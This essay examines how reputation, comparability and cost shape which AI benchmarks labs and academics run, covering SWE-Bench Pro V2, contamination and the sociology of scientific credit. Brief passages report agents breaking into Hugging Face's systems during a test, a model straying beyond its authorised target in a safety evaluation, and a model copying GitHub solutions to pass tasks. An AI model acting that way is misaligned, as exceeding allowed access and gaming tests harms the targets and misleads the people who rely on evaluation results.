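# How reputation shapes which AI evaluations academic groups and commercial labs choose

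## What are shared benchmarks, and who decides which ones get run?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which many groups use to compare AI systems. A leaderboard is a public ranking of systems, either by their benchmark scores or by users' votes, and the state of the art (SOTA) is the best published score on a benchmark. Companies quote these scores when they launch a model, and journalists repeat them. Regulators use them too. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) notes that the European Union's AI Act makes benchmarks one factor in deciding which general-purpose models count as a systemic risk.

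Nobody can run every test. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites a review that covered 445 benchmarks just for language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, and one run of a demanding test can cost tens of thousands of dollars. The choice of tests affects how the technology develops, because developers tend to work on what they measure.

### One benchmark, taken apart

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) lists four components of a benchmark: a problem, a standard dataset, a metric and a public leaderboard. One example is SWE-Bench Pro V2, a test of programming skill that Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) made at two companies, Scale AI and Reflection AI.

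The problem is to change a piece of real software. In each of the 642 tasks, an AI agent (a language model that can run commands and edit files) gets a written instruction and the code of an open-source project as it stood before human programmers made the change. The agent has 50 minutes. The dataset also contains the programmers' own solution and a set of tests (small programs that check whether the new code behaves as it should), both hidden from the agent. A script copies the agent's changes into a fresh copy of the project, runs the hidden tests and records a pass or a fail. The metric is the percentage of tasks passed.

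Claude Opus 5, a model from Anthropic, tops the resulting table with 99.4%. Claude Fable 5.1 follows with 99.1%, and the weakest of the eleven systems scores 87.2%. The top two differ by two tasks, and Dan and colleagues warn that such small differences are not differences in capability.

Those percentages depend a good deal on human judgement. V2 is a repaired version of an older set of 731 tasks, and the repair team changed or removed 480 of them. One discarded wording told the agent to fall back on a folder's name. Two agents reported "Sample.app", and the hidden test failed them because it required "Sample". The figure of 480 overstates how wrong the old scores were, since 223 of the changes affected only grading files, many of them to make the script run a narrower set of tests. Still, the older version marked some correct answers as failures.

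### What else moves a score

A language model by itself only produces text. To work on a task, it needs a harness, the software that supplies it with tools, memory and prompts during a test. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the tasks on the original SWE-Bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own product. That 9.5-point gain is about twice the 4.9-point gap between the best and worst of the six leading models in the standard harness.

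Zhang and colleagues conclude that on long tasks the harness often matters more than the model, at least among models of similar strength. This looks too strong as a general rule. When Dan and colleagues ran three models in three harnesses on V2, two models' scores varied by less than two points across harnesses and the third's by 7.5 (though scores so close to 100% have little room to vary). *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites another benchmark on which scores varied by 4.9 points across five harnesses and 16.8 points across twelve models, mostly from single runs. The harness's effect depends on the model and the test, and readers can't tell how large it was from a percentage alone.

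Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out, can depend heavily on the harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the operator's Standard harness, where a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% in a second harness, which preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. OpenAI had already pushed for such settings. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that they raised an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games, and recommends that evaluators use them because they match the company's products. ARC Prize defends its Standard harness as the like-for-like comparison across companies, and now publishes both results. Customers want to know how the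 product performs, while scientists comparing models want the same conditions for all of them, and whoever chooses the harness decides which of these the score reflects.

The other big problem is contamination, where test items leak into training data and a model may recall an answer instead of working it out. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists four ways this can happen. Developers who collect web text in bulk may pick up the benchmark's own files, or blog posts and teaching material that discuss its questions. Later training sets may contain questions and answers similar to the benchmark's. Some developers may also add test items on purpose.

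*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured how exposure to test material during training affects a model's score. Singh wrote new multiple-choice coding tasks whose right answers depended on secrets that no model could deduce, then trained two copies of each model, each on the secrets for a different half of the tasks. On the same tasks, copies that had learned the secrets were 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points more accurate than copies that had not. The experiment shows that exposure caused the gain, but it covered only artificial tasks and two models, so these figures are not a reliable correction for a commercial model's score.

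Leaks in published models can be much larger. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes tests of four public base models, meaning models before their final round of training. One of them, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base from the Chinese company Baidu, answered a question from HumanEval, an older programming benchmark, and then wrote out the next test questions in order, with solutions, including a typo from the original. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval. When the researchers marked every leaked item as wrong, its average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first place among the four to last. That correction is harsh, since the model could surely have solved some of those items without having seen them, so the word-for-word copying is stronger evidence of a leak than the drop in score.

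SWE-Bench Pro V2 handles only part of this problem. Its harness cuts the agent off from the internet because, in an earlier round, one model copied solutions from the code-sharing site GitHub on 351 tasks and passed only 237 of them once the testers blocked the site. But the public fixes are older than the models being tested, so the models may have memorised them during training, and Dan and colleagues concede that their precautions don't prevent this. Even a score free of copying and memorisation doesn't show whether the test measures what it claims to, a question psychologists call construct validity.

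### Capability and safety evaluations

SWE-Bench Pro V2 is a capability evaluation, a test of what a system can do. A safety evaluation tests whether a system could cause harm, tends to behave harmfully, or resists misuse. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. OpenAI then built a safety evaluation that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it strays beyond its authorised target. OpenAI described the results when it launched GPT-6 Astra that September. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards of the released product, strayed 48% of the time, and Astra never did. This is a first-party evaluation because the developer ran it. In a third-party evaluation, an outside body does the testing.

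Some tests are both capability and safety evaluations. A test of dangerous capabilities measures whether a system has a skill that could do serious damage if misused, such as breaking into computers, and the result bears on whether release is wise. The same score can therefore serve as a warning or an advertisement. In one sentence of its launch text for Astra, OpenAI said the model had maxed out two tests, scoring 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. The software developer Simon Willison found the strong security results unsurprising after the Hugging Face incident.

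### Four decisions

"Choosing a benchmark" can mean deciding which evaluation to build, run, publish or optimise for. Different people often make these decisions, and reputation may not influence them all equally.

Building a benchmark is slow work. The repairs to SWE-Bench Pro took 23 engineers 404 hours, on top of the work of building the original, and builders get credit mainly if others adopt the result. The work also continues after release. The team behind Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks that an agent does by typing commands, recently removed eight tasks, two of them because every model of the latest generation solved them every time. Competitors sometimes help with repairs. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports that Z.ai, a lab whose own models appear in such rankings, published a repaired version of an earlier Terminal-Bench. By Z.ai's account, the fixes to the test environment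 alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%.

Developers run benchmarks repeatedly during training to see whether a change has helped. Results they keep private can't earn them admiration, so cost and usefulness should matter most in choosing these tests. Organisations that run tests for an audience are in a different position. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the rulebook of a widely read leaderboard, lists nine evaluations in its main index and fourteen "legacy" ones, including several that were standard a year or two ago, but SWE-Bench Pro is on neither list.

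Reputation can influence evaluations most directly at publication, because the publisher chooses both the result and what to compare it with. After Astra's launch, the comparison that spread was 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two scores came from different harnesses, and admits that the outlet's own launch coverage made the same comparison without mentioning the difference.

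Optimising means shaping a model to raise its score on a particular test. Developers can do this without contamination, by training on similar tasks or tuning the format of the answers rather than using the test items themselves. This is called benchmaxxing. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports one sign of it: the success rate of the model Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0% when researchers slightly altered 89 familiar coding tasks. Over-fitting to the familiar versions would explain the fall, but so would the altered tasks being harder. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, thinks choosing the target is the difficult part: "Hill-climbing is easy, knowing what to hill-climb is hard."

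### Who chooses, and what they need

Academic groups are university teams that depend mainly on publications and grants. They need papers that reviewers accept, and their members need academic posts over the course of their careers. A benchmark can help them as a way to measure results in a paper about something else, or as the subject of a paper.

Commercial labs, the companies that develop and sell AI models, need customers, capital and staff who could work elsewhere. They also need permission to operate, which in Europe now depends partly on evaluations. Branford and Kraft list what a lab gains from beating the state of the art: praise, recognition, downloads, citations and trust. Only some of these are reputation in the academic sense. Downloads are closer to sales, and a lab can want them without caring about its standing among academics. The stakes are high enough for labs to spend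 heavily on a good result. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing for a high score on an earlier ARC-AGI test.

Government institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute, don't sell products. The UK institute tests advanced models, in some cases before release. Its position suggests that it needs access to models, which the labs can grant or refuse, and findings that ministers can use. A test of whether a model helps with cyberattacks suits it better than another ranking of coding assistants.

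Non-profit evaluators fall between academic groups and commercial labs. METR is best known for estimating the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, measured by how long the tasks take humans. Epoch AI tracks trends in the field and studies benchmarks themselves. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports Epoch AI's finding that one model's score on a science quiz varied between 74% and 80% depending on the test settings. Both organizations need funders and a reputation for independence, and these needs can conflict. OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, and according to Branford and Kraft, neither party disclosed this until OpenAI released a model with a striking score on it.

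Leaderboard operators need models to rank and an audience that trusts the ranking. Arena, which grew out of research at the University of California, Berkeley, shows users two anonymous answers and has them vote for the better one. By July 2026 it had collected 7.15 million votes on 369 models, according to TechCentral's *AI Barometer* (2026). Artificial Analysis picks tests instead, and sometimes takes them from interested parties. It launched a cybersecurity index that combines open benchmarks with ones from partners including IBM and the chipmaker Nvidia (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

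One of these groups might report a score on SWE-Bench Pro because it expects recognition for a high number, because it wants a figure readers can compare with everyone else's, because the test is ready-made and can be graded automatically, or because it believes that repairing real software is the right thing to measure. The published result would look the same in each case, so we can't tell from a benchmark's popularity alone how much groups chose it for recognition and how much for comparability, convenience or merit.

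## Why would a scientist's reputation affect what they choose to measure?

A university researcher who publishes a result lets anyone use it for free and gets no immediate raise. In return, the researcher gets credit. Colleagues cite the work and remember who did it when they award jobs, grants and prizes. Sociologists, philosophers and economists have built theories of science on this exchange. They disagree about whether scientists want credit for its own sake or for the benefits it brings, and about whether competing for it leads scientists to work on the right problems.

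### Credit for being first

The American sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1957 that science as an institution prizes originality, and that scientists rely on their colleagues to confirm that their work is original. Colleagues follow the priority rule, which gives credit for a result to whoever reaches it first. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz fought bitterly over who had invented calculus first, though each had done the work himself. Under this rule, scientists have to pick problems that colleagues think are worth solving and that nobody else will solve sooner.

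Merton (1968), in *Behavior patterns of scientists*, rejected as mythology the idea that such racing began with modern, crowded science. Some readers had drawn that conclusion from James Watson's memoir of the discovery of DNA's structure.

Merton's *The Matthew Effect in Science*, from the same year, adds that credit goes to those who already have it. Merton drew on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates in the United States. When a famous scientist and an unknown one write a paper together, or make the same discovery separately, the famous one tends to get most of the credit. One laureate described a man who proposed an experiment but could find nobody to run it. Others later ran it and won the Nobel Prize, and he became "a footnote". Merton named the pattern after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew, in which those who have much receive more.

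Merton trusted this testimony because it came from people who had gained from the pattern, but it can't show how large the effect is. He also thought readers had some reason to pay laureates more attention, because laureates chose more important problems and held back their weaker papers.

Merton cites a study of psychologists which suggested that about half the research reports in their core journals would reach 1% of them or fewer in the first couple of months. The author's identity accounted for 15 to 23% of the psychologists' choices of what to read. Benchmarks also compete for attention, because a test becomes useful for comparison only when many groups run it. By Merton's reasoning, a test from a famous group has an advantage over an equally good one from an unknown group.

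That is an extrapolation, since Merton's figures concern articles. But he also told a story that suggests how much a name can matter. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science turned down a paper that was missing the name of its author, the physicist Lord Rayleigh, then found merit in it after learning who wrote it. Merton conceded that such stories were mostly anecdote and gossip, and that nobody really knew how often editors and referees behaved this way.

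Recognition also brings equipment, staff and students. Six American universities trained 22% of people with doctorates in the physical and biological sciences, but 69% of those who went on to win Nobel Prizes. The figures don't show whether this difference comes from better training or better recruits. Either way, an eminent group has more resources for its next problem and more influence over which problems its students learn to find interesting.

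### Credit as something to spend

The French philosopher Bruno Latour spent two years in the 1970s observing a hormone laboratory at the Salk Institute in California. The scientists there talked about credit almost daily. They shared it, wasted it and accused each other of stealing it. But *Laboratory Life*, his book with the British sociologist Steve Woolgar, reports that none of their twenty interviewees mentioned credit when explaining why they had joined the laboratory or picked a problem or method (Latour and Woolgar, 1979).

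Latour and Woolgar concluded that scientists need credibility, meaning that others believe their results and will back their future work, and that praise is secondary. Credible results bring positions and grants, which pay for instruments and staff. These produce data for new papers, which bring more credibility. The cycle has no final reward, and scientists try to keep it going and speed it up.

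The career of one scientist, given the pseudonym Dietrich, shows the difference between winning recognition and gaining the means to do more research. He trained in Munich because it was more prestigious and more interesting than Bern. He went into neurophysiology partly because the field was "not crowded". He said with a laugh that he had become the world expert on one enzyme, which he had purified 30,000 times where earlier researchers had stopped at 1,000 and called it pure. After ten years he had no awards and fewer than eight citations a year. But he had moved to a rich institute and a busier field, the study of small proteins called peptides. Germany had few peptide specialists, and institutions there were offering him space, technicians and independence.

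Credibility directly affects measurement, because a scientist's standard for an acceptable measurement can depend on who will read it. In one scene, two researchers look at readings from a radiation counter. The younger one thinks the figures aren't bad, but the older one replies that they are too close to background noise, and that with this much noise "you can't convince people", adding that he means good people.

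A second case involves the hormone somatostatin. Diabetes researchers wanted to measure the effects of insulin, but another hormone, glucagon, kept disturbing their readings. Somatostatin suppresses glucagon, and the researchers adopted it at once. Latour and Woolgar argue that they did so because it improved their own measurements, and that any credit to its discoverers was an afterthought.

A group might adopt a benchmark because it makes the group's next paper more convincing. Reputation and usefulness are hard to treat as rival explanations for that choice, because a sound test that readers recognise helps a group learn something and persuade others of it, and most groups want to do both.

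### Rivals as judges

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu had a harsher view of the same competition. In *La spécificité du champ scientifique* (1975), he described science as a contest for a monopoly on scientific authority, which combines technical ability with social power. The people who judge a scientist's work are mostly competitors for the same authority.

In *The Peculiar History of Scientific Reason*, Bourdieu (1991) divides a scientist's capital into two kinds. Scientific authority comes from competitors who recognise that the scientist has solved a problem they consider legitimate. Social authority comes from institutions, for example through a post at a famous university. The two are hard to separate in practice, because knowing where a scientist works tends to influence how people judge the results. Bourdieu thought this happened more in fields with less independence from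 outside powers.

Scientists with strong reputations tend to defend the standards by which they earned them, while others may do better by attacking those standards. For example, a group that built its reputation on an established benchmark could lose some of it if researchers abandon the benchmark, and a newcomer can gain recognition by showing that the benchmark is broken.

Bourdieu thought scientists rely on a feel for the game rather than calculation, and experience it as a sense of what is interesting. If he was right, the silence of Latour's interviewees about credit proves little. They could have described their interests truthfully, and those interests could still have followed the rewards of their field.

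As Koch and Peterson (2024) observe in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Merton and Bourdieu both held that scientists produce research mainly for other scientists. Neither was describing a company that announces a test result to its customers.

### Curiosity, and the trouble with a theory that always fits

Scientists also act from curiosity and conviction. One of the Salk scientists wanted to know how learning works in the brain, and Latour and Woolgar question whether this should be read as an indirect wish for credit. One of Merton's laureates recalled that early in his career he was given a problem with "no risk", because the method was already well established. He chose another on which nothing was known, and it led to one of his main contributions. Someone seeking credit might have made the same choice, but so might someone who found the safe problem dull. Similarly, an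 AI researcher may build a test for a dangerous skill because they are afraid of models having it.

A defender of Bourdieu can explain all of these cases, and this is a worse problem for the theory than the cases themselves. Bourdieu writes that every scientific choice, whether of topic, method or place of publication, is in some respect a strategy of investment. On this view, a group that runs a popular benchmark is seeking a safe return, a group that runs an obscure one is seeking distinction, and a group that refuses to run any is protecting the capital it has. If every choice confirms the theory, we can't use it to predict which one a group will make.

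Latour and Woolgar call Bourdieu's explanation of why scientists take an interest in each other's work tautological. But they recommend their own model because it fits any motive, whether a scientist wants a permanent post, an end to human misery or the truth. Such a model can describe how a laboratory keeps operating, but it does little to explain why a group chose one test over another.

A useful theory has to predict when reputation will matter more and when it will matter less. Ideally, it would also predict what happens when the credit attached to a test changes while its cost and quality stay the same.

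### Whitley: sciences as organisations for doing work

Richard Whitley, a British sociologist at Manchester Business School, tried to explain why the sciences differ so much. Physicists largely agree on which problems matter and who is good at solving them, while scholars of management agree on neither. In *The Intellectual and Social Organization of the Sciences* (1984), he treated each field as a way of organising work, comparable to a firm or a profession.

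In a firm, managers assign tasks and pay people to do them. In what Whitley calls a reputational work organisation, researchers choose their own tasks and publish the results, and colleagues decide how much those results matter by using or ignoring them. These judgements influence who gets jobs, funds and equipment, so researchers choose tasks they expect colleagues to find useful. This only works if a good reputation brings rewards, and if the field has shared standards of competence and a common technical language that let strangers judge each other's work.

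Colleagues reward new results, so nobody can specify the work fully in advance. But colleagues also have to understand a result and build on it, so a researcher's work can't differ too much from theirs. Whitley argues that fields handle this tension differently depending on two conditions, mutual dependence and task uncertainty.

Mutual dependence is how far researchers need one another's results and approval to gain a reputation. Its functional side is how far they must use one another's results and methods. A chemist who claims to have made a new compound must identify it by procedures other chemists accept, whereas a literary critic can write an admired book about *Middlemarch* without using the last critic's methods. The strategic side is how far researchers must persuade colleagues that their problem deserves attention. Physicists who want time on one of the world's few large particle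 accelerators have to convince much of their field, but a chemist can prosper in a specialism without convincing other chemists that it is central.

Task uncertainty is how unsure researchers are about which problems matter and what their results show. It is technical when methods give unreliable results or researchers disagree about how to interpret the results, and strategic when they disagree about which problems are worth solving. Suppose two AI systems score 80% and 60% on a programming test. Doubt about whether the first is the better programmer is technical uncertainty, and doubt about whether programming is the right thing to test is strategic uncertainty.

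Whitley expects the following when these conditions change:

- When functional dependence rises, researchers specialise more narrowly and standardise their methods, because their results have to fit together. Their papers become shorter and more technical.
- When strategic dependence rises, researchers compete harder over which problems are central, and they coordinate their plans more closely. The field develops a ranking of problems. This tends to happen when a small number of people control the money, the equipment or the main journals.
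- When technical uncertainty rises, results depend more on local skill, and researchers need longer explanations to defend them. When it falls, people who have never met can compare results, and groups can see more easily who is ahead.
- When strategic uncertainty rises, groups pursue a wider range of problems according to local taste. When it falls, they gather around the same few.

These conditions limit one another. If a field's methods give ambiguous results, nobody can safely build on anyone else's findings, so high technical uncertainty rules out high functional dependence. Of the sixteen possible combinations of high and low, Whitley thought only seven were stable. Five of his examples look like this:

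| Field, as Whitley saw it | Functional dependence | Strategic dependence | Technical uncertainty | Strategic uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics after 1945 | high | high | low | low |
| Twentieth-century chemistry | high | low | low | low |
| English-speaking economics | low | high | high | low |
| Artificial intelligence | high | low | low | high |
| Management studies | low | low | high | high |

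Whitley grouped AI with engineering and biomedical research. People in these fields relied on each other's techniques but pursued many different goals for several audiences, and no single elite could tell them all what mattered. This grouping may be out of date, because benchmarking, which Koch and Peterson class as a formal method of evaluation, has since spread through AI.

The distinction between functional and strategic dependence helps explain why groups choose a benchmark. In functional dependence, a group may run a test because earlier papers used it and new results couldn't otherwise be compared with the old ones. This is close to what people usually mean by comparability. In strategic dependence, which is closer to the pursuit of recognition, a group may run a test because influential colleagues regard it as the one that matters. Both reasons usually favor the same test, but they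 lead to different choices when leading researchers lose respect for a test that everyone has used. Comparability is the better explanation if groups keep reporting that test, while recognition is the better explanation if they quickly replace it with whatever the leaders now admire.

Whitley also explains that colleagues can influence a scientist's research through reputation only if the employer lets them. Universities mostly do, since they rely on other specialists' opinions when they appoint and promote people. A company or government laboratory has its own goals, and it can assign tasks, forbid publication and promote someone for work that outsiders never see.

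Employers and colleagues in the field compete for control of a scientist's work. The more an employer controls pay and equipment and judges results by its own criteria, the less the wider field can determine what that employer's staff study and how. But if employers hire mainly on outside reputation, their researchers have good reason to keep impressing outsiders, and a well-known researcher who dislikes an assignment can threaten to leave. A field's boundaries therefore need not match those of any institution, a point that *Social organization of knowledge* also takes from Whitley. Two people may read the same journals and attend the same conferences while one answers mainly to colleagues in the field and the other to a manager.

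Whitley's evidence is limited because he compared fields by reading their histories and had no instrument for measuring dependence or uncertainty, so "high" and "low" are his own judgements. Fields also change. The economist Foss, who admires Whitley's scheme, thought in *Is there a Reputational Hierarchy in Management?* (2007) that management was already acquiring shared methods and a clearer ranking of specialisms, though he admitted he had no solid evidence.

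Still, Whitley's account has an advantage over Bourdieu's because evidence could show it to be wrong. If a field acquired reliable shared methods and a single dominant funder, but its members kept choosing problems as varied as before, that would seriously weaken his account.

### Does the race for credit spread people out?

None of this settles whether the pursuit of credit is good for science, a question Merton raised in 1968 and left open. Having several groups work independently on a problem makes a solution more likely, but at some point one more group adds almost nothing. Merton asked how anyone could estimate the best amount of duplication.

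In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher imagines scientists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray images or build physical models and see what fits, and everyone agrees that X-rays are more promising. If each scientist picks the method most likely to work, they all pick X-rays, and nobody tries physical models, which might have succeeded where X-rays failed.

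Now suppose the scientists want credit. Each scientist's expected reward from a method is roughly its probability of success divided by the number of people using it, because they share the chance of winning. Once enough people are working with X-rays, the less promising method offers the next person a better chance of credit, and some scientists switch. Selfish scientists can therefore divide their labour better than scientists who care only about using the method most likely to succeed. A public-spirited scientist might also volunteer for the neglected method without wanting credit.

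Michael Strevens, also a philosopher, used a similar approach to explain why runners-up get so little reward. *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) treats a reward system as a way to distribute effort among research programmes with the same goal. Once somebody has found the structure of a molecule, finding it again brings society little further benefit. Strevens argues that the priority rule suits this situation especially well because it rewards the first success, which brings nearly all the benefit.

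This account only partly fits benchmarks. A group still contributes something if it matches the top score with a cheaper or simpler method, or repeats the result and shows that it wasn't a fluke. A lead can also be almost meaningless, as with the two-task gap at the top of SWE-Bench Pro V2. And Kitcher and Strevens mostly considered different routes to one goal, where the prize is the same whichever route succeeds. Groups choosing between benchmarks are choosing between goals, some of which bring far more credit than others.

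In an invented example, sixty equally capable groups each choose one of two benchmarks. The top scorer on benchmark A earns 100 units of credit, and the top scorer on B earns 20. Groups on the same benchmark are equally likely to come top, so each group's expected credit is the top scorer's credit divided by the number of groups on that benchmark. Groups keep moving to the benchmark with the higher expected credit until 50 are on A and 10 are on B, where every group expects 2 units (100/50 and 20/10). No group then gains by switching. For example, an eleventh group on B would expect only about 1.8 units.

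Suppose also that each group has an independent 5% chance of making a real advance, as opposed to just getting the top score. There is no advance on a benchmark only if every group working on it fails, so with *n* groups the probability of at least one advance is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. That gives 92% for A and 40% for B. With 30 groups on each, it would be 79% for both, and the chance of advances on both benchmarks would rise from 37% to 62%. Moving one group from A to B would lower A's probability by about 0.4 percentage points and raise B's by about 3. If both benchmarks matter equally, the pursuit of credit has led too many groups to work on A and too few on B.

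The conclusion depends mostly on the assumption that advances on A and B are equally important. If all that matters is that somebody advances on something, the split makes no difference, because the probability of that is 95% either way. If an advance on A were worth about eight times as much as one on B, the ideal split would be 50 and 10. Even if credit matched importance exactly, at five to one, the best split would be 46 and 14, so A would still be slightly overcrowded.

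The unequal prizes matter too. If A and B had carried the same credit, the groups would have split 30 and 30 without anyone planning it, as Kitcher would expect. It also matters that the top group always collects the prize, whether or not there has been a real advance. Giving credit only for real advances would make things worse in this example. Nobody would choose B, because a lone group there would have a 5% chance of winning 20 units, an expected value of 1, while each of sixty groups on A could expect about 1.6.

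Other assumptions could shift the result either way. If the 50 groups on A all try the same idea, they will tend to succeed or fail together, and most of them are redundant. If they learn from each other's published attempts, they may achieve more than the formula predicts. Neglecting B does less harm if an advance on A carries over to it. The prize for A may also grow as more groups compete, since beating 49 rivals is more impressive than beating nine, and a larger prize would draw still more groups to A.

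### When disclosure is a cost

All of these accounts assume that a researcher gains by making results public. The economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David examine when that is true in *Toward a New Economics of Science* (1994). They argue that the essential difference between academic and commercial research is how researchers are rewarded, not their subject or method. A chemist could run the same experiment at a university and at a drug company, but the different rewards would affect whether the result is published.

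In open science, the priority rule rewards disclosure by giving credit to whoever publishes a discovery first. Society benefits when knowledge circulates, because many people can use the same knowledge without depleting it, but a discoverer can't easily charge for something everyone knows. Credit gives scientists another reward, and they have to reveal a discovery to claim it. The rule also makes scientists easier to supervise, because outsiders can check who published first but can't easily tell whether a scientist who found nothing was lazy or unlucky.

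Dasgupta and David also saw drawbacks to this competition. If only winners were paid, research would be a very risky career, which is one reason universities pay a basic salary, partly for teaching. Rivals may also hide their data and methods until they are ready to publish.

Disclosing a discovery often hurts a company, because it profits from knowing things its competitors don't. It may instead keep the discovery secret, or patent it and sell the right to use it. Companies publish some research, for instance to attract researchers who care about their own reputations, but they have to weigh this benefit against what competitors will learn.

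Companies can get round this trade-off with a benchmark score. A commercial lab can announce that its model has the highest score and say almost nothing about how it built the model. Mathematicians could once get credit in a similar way, though today one who announced a theorem and withheld the proof would get little. In 1535 Niccolò Tartaglia won a public contest by solving all thirty problems his rival set, most of them cubic equations, and he kept his method to himself. Spectators didn't need to know the method as long as they trusted the contest.

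## How did benchmark scores become a source of reputation in machine learning?

For its first thirty years, most of AI had no contest like Tartaglia's. Researchers earned recognition through promising theories, striking demonstrations and the approval of a few eminent colleagues. By the 2000s they could earn it with a record score on a shared dataset. The US military's research agency did much to cause this change, mainly because it wanted to know what its funding was producing.

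### An accidental standard

Researchers began testing rival methods on the same data before the agency took up the practice. Around 1960, several American research groups were trying to make computers read handwritten characters, and each tested its method on its own samples. Highleyman and Kamentsky, at Bell Labs, had 50 people write out the alphabet and the ten digits, then used a scanner to turn the 1,800 characters into punched cards. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) treats this dataset as the first of three turning points in the history of benchmarking.

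Highleyman and Kamentsky used the cards to check other people's results. Bledsoe and Browning had reported that their method recognised 78.4% of hand-printed characters. When Highleyman and Kamentsky rebuilt the method and ran it on their own data, it recognised 19.6% (random guessing among 36 characters would get about 3%). The gap shows that comparing two groups' figures meant little when each came from different data. It doesn't show that anyone had cheated, since the new handwriting may have been harder to read.

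Other groups asked for the cards, and Highleyman mailed copies to anyone who paid for the copying and shipping. He called the dataset an "unintended, incomplete, yet interesting, available and temporary standard" and thought a proper one would need more careful design, but people used it anyway. Bledsoe trained his method on data from 40 of the writers and tested it on the other ten, which Orr and Kang think was probably the first recorded use of separate training and test data.

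Highleyman offered no prize, and groups wanted his cards more because they were available and made results comparable than because they sought recognition. Still, the cards affected reputations. Orr and Kang argue that character-recognition methods gained legitimacy only after someone had tested them on Highleyman's data.

### Approval without tests

The cards didn't change how the rest of AI judged its work. The field's leaders wanted to build machines that think but disagreed about what that meant. Koch and Peterson describe rival camps gathered around a few founders, with no measurement that all of them accepted.

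The military research agency ARPA, later renamed DARPA, had a policy of funding people rather than projects. In 1963 it gave the Massachusetts Institute of Technology $2.2 million, much of which went to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI. Edward Feigenbaum, another leading researcher, recalled that the students of a few such people were "in" and everyone else was "out". The same people helped the agency plan its next projects. Its managers often lacked the expertise to judge the work, and a history that DARPA commissioned describes them watching how confident a speaker seemed and how the other grantees reacted.

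Publicity also affected researchers' reputations. Frank Rosenblatt became famous for the perceptron, an early neural network (a program that learns by adjusting the connections between many simple units). Minsky resented the attention and thought the work lacked rigour. In 1969 he and Seymour Papert published a book proving that perceptrons couldn't solve certain simple problems. The book hurt Rosenblatt badly and put most researchers off neural networks for years, although networks with extra layers later overcame the limitation.

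### Paying for the best score

Researchers in speech recognition had a worse problem, because influential people had stopped believing in their field. In 1969 John Pierce, a senior executive at Bell Labs, compared the field's appeal to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline. American funders mostly stopped supporting speech and language research until 1986, apart from one more attempt between 1972 and 1975.

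A wider collapse followed in the late 1980s, when companies lost faith in expert systems, programs that draw conclusions from rules written by hand. Koch and Peterson present benchmarking as DARPA's answer to this collapse, but the older distrust of speech research seems to have mattered more at the start, since the proposal came in 1985, before the worst of the downturn.

It came from Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager with a small budget, who wanted to show at once what the agency was getting for its grants. His idea became the common task framework, in which teams compete on the same data under the same metric:

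1. DARPA chose a problem with military or commercial uses and reduced it to a task that a machine could attempt, such as transcribing recorded speech.
2. Every team built a system for that task.
3. Each system transcribed recordings that its builders had never seen, and evaluators counted the words it got right. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, prepared test data and ran the evaluations.
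4. The team with the best score won the grant, and all the teams had to share their methods.

DARPA let companies compete alongside universities, so the last step also made companies disclose methods that they might have preferred to keep secret.

Charles Wayne, who had come to DARPA from the National Security Agency, ran the first contest in 1987 with two systems. One, from Raj Reddy's team at Carnegie Mellon University, relied on hand-written rules about language. The other, from the company BBN Technologies, used a hidden Markov model, which learns from recordings how likely sounds and words are to follow one another and then picks the most probable transcription. BBN's system won narrowly. Wayne invited five more teams the following year, and the statistical model beat the hand-written rules decisively.

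Orr and Kang say that Wayne introduced the framework in 1986, but Campolo (2025), in *State-of-the-Art*, follows the linguist Mark Liberman, who traces its conventions back to the 1970s.

The result mattered for reputations because linguists had looked down on the winning method. John Makhoul, who helped build BBN's system, told Koch and Peterson that theorists had dismissed hidden Markov models as "dumb engineering". BBN could win without persuading them. Makhoul's account comes from the winning side, and two systems are a small sample of two approaches. The metric was crude, since it ignored how much each word mattered to the meaning, but it produced a winner after years of argument had failed to.

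Researchers complained at first that the contests were like being back in first grade. Before long, some were testing their systems every hour. Liberman called these cycles of training and testing addictive and compared them to gambling. Some groups joined without any DARPA funding, which is the best early sign that a score had value apart from the grant. They may also have come for the data, or to see how their rivals' systems worked.

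### From grants to papers

DARPA had introduced scores to decide whom to fund, but other researchers then began using them to judge whose work deserved attention. They set up leaderboards, on which a big jump in score suggested an important new method and a small one suggested routine progress. In 1993 a Bell Labs group released MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that anyone could use, and conferences started holding contests without DARPA or NIST.

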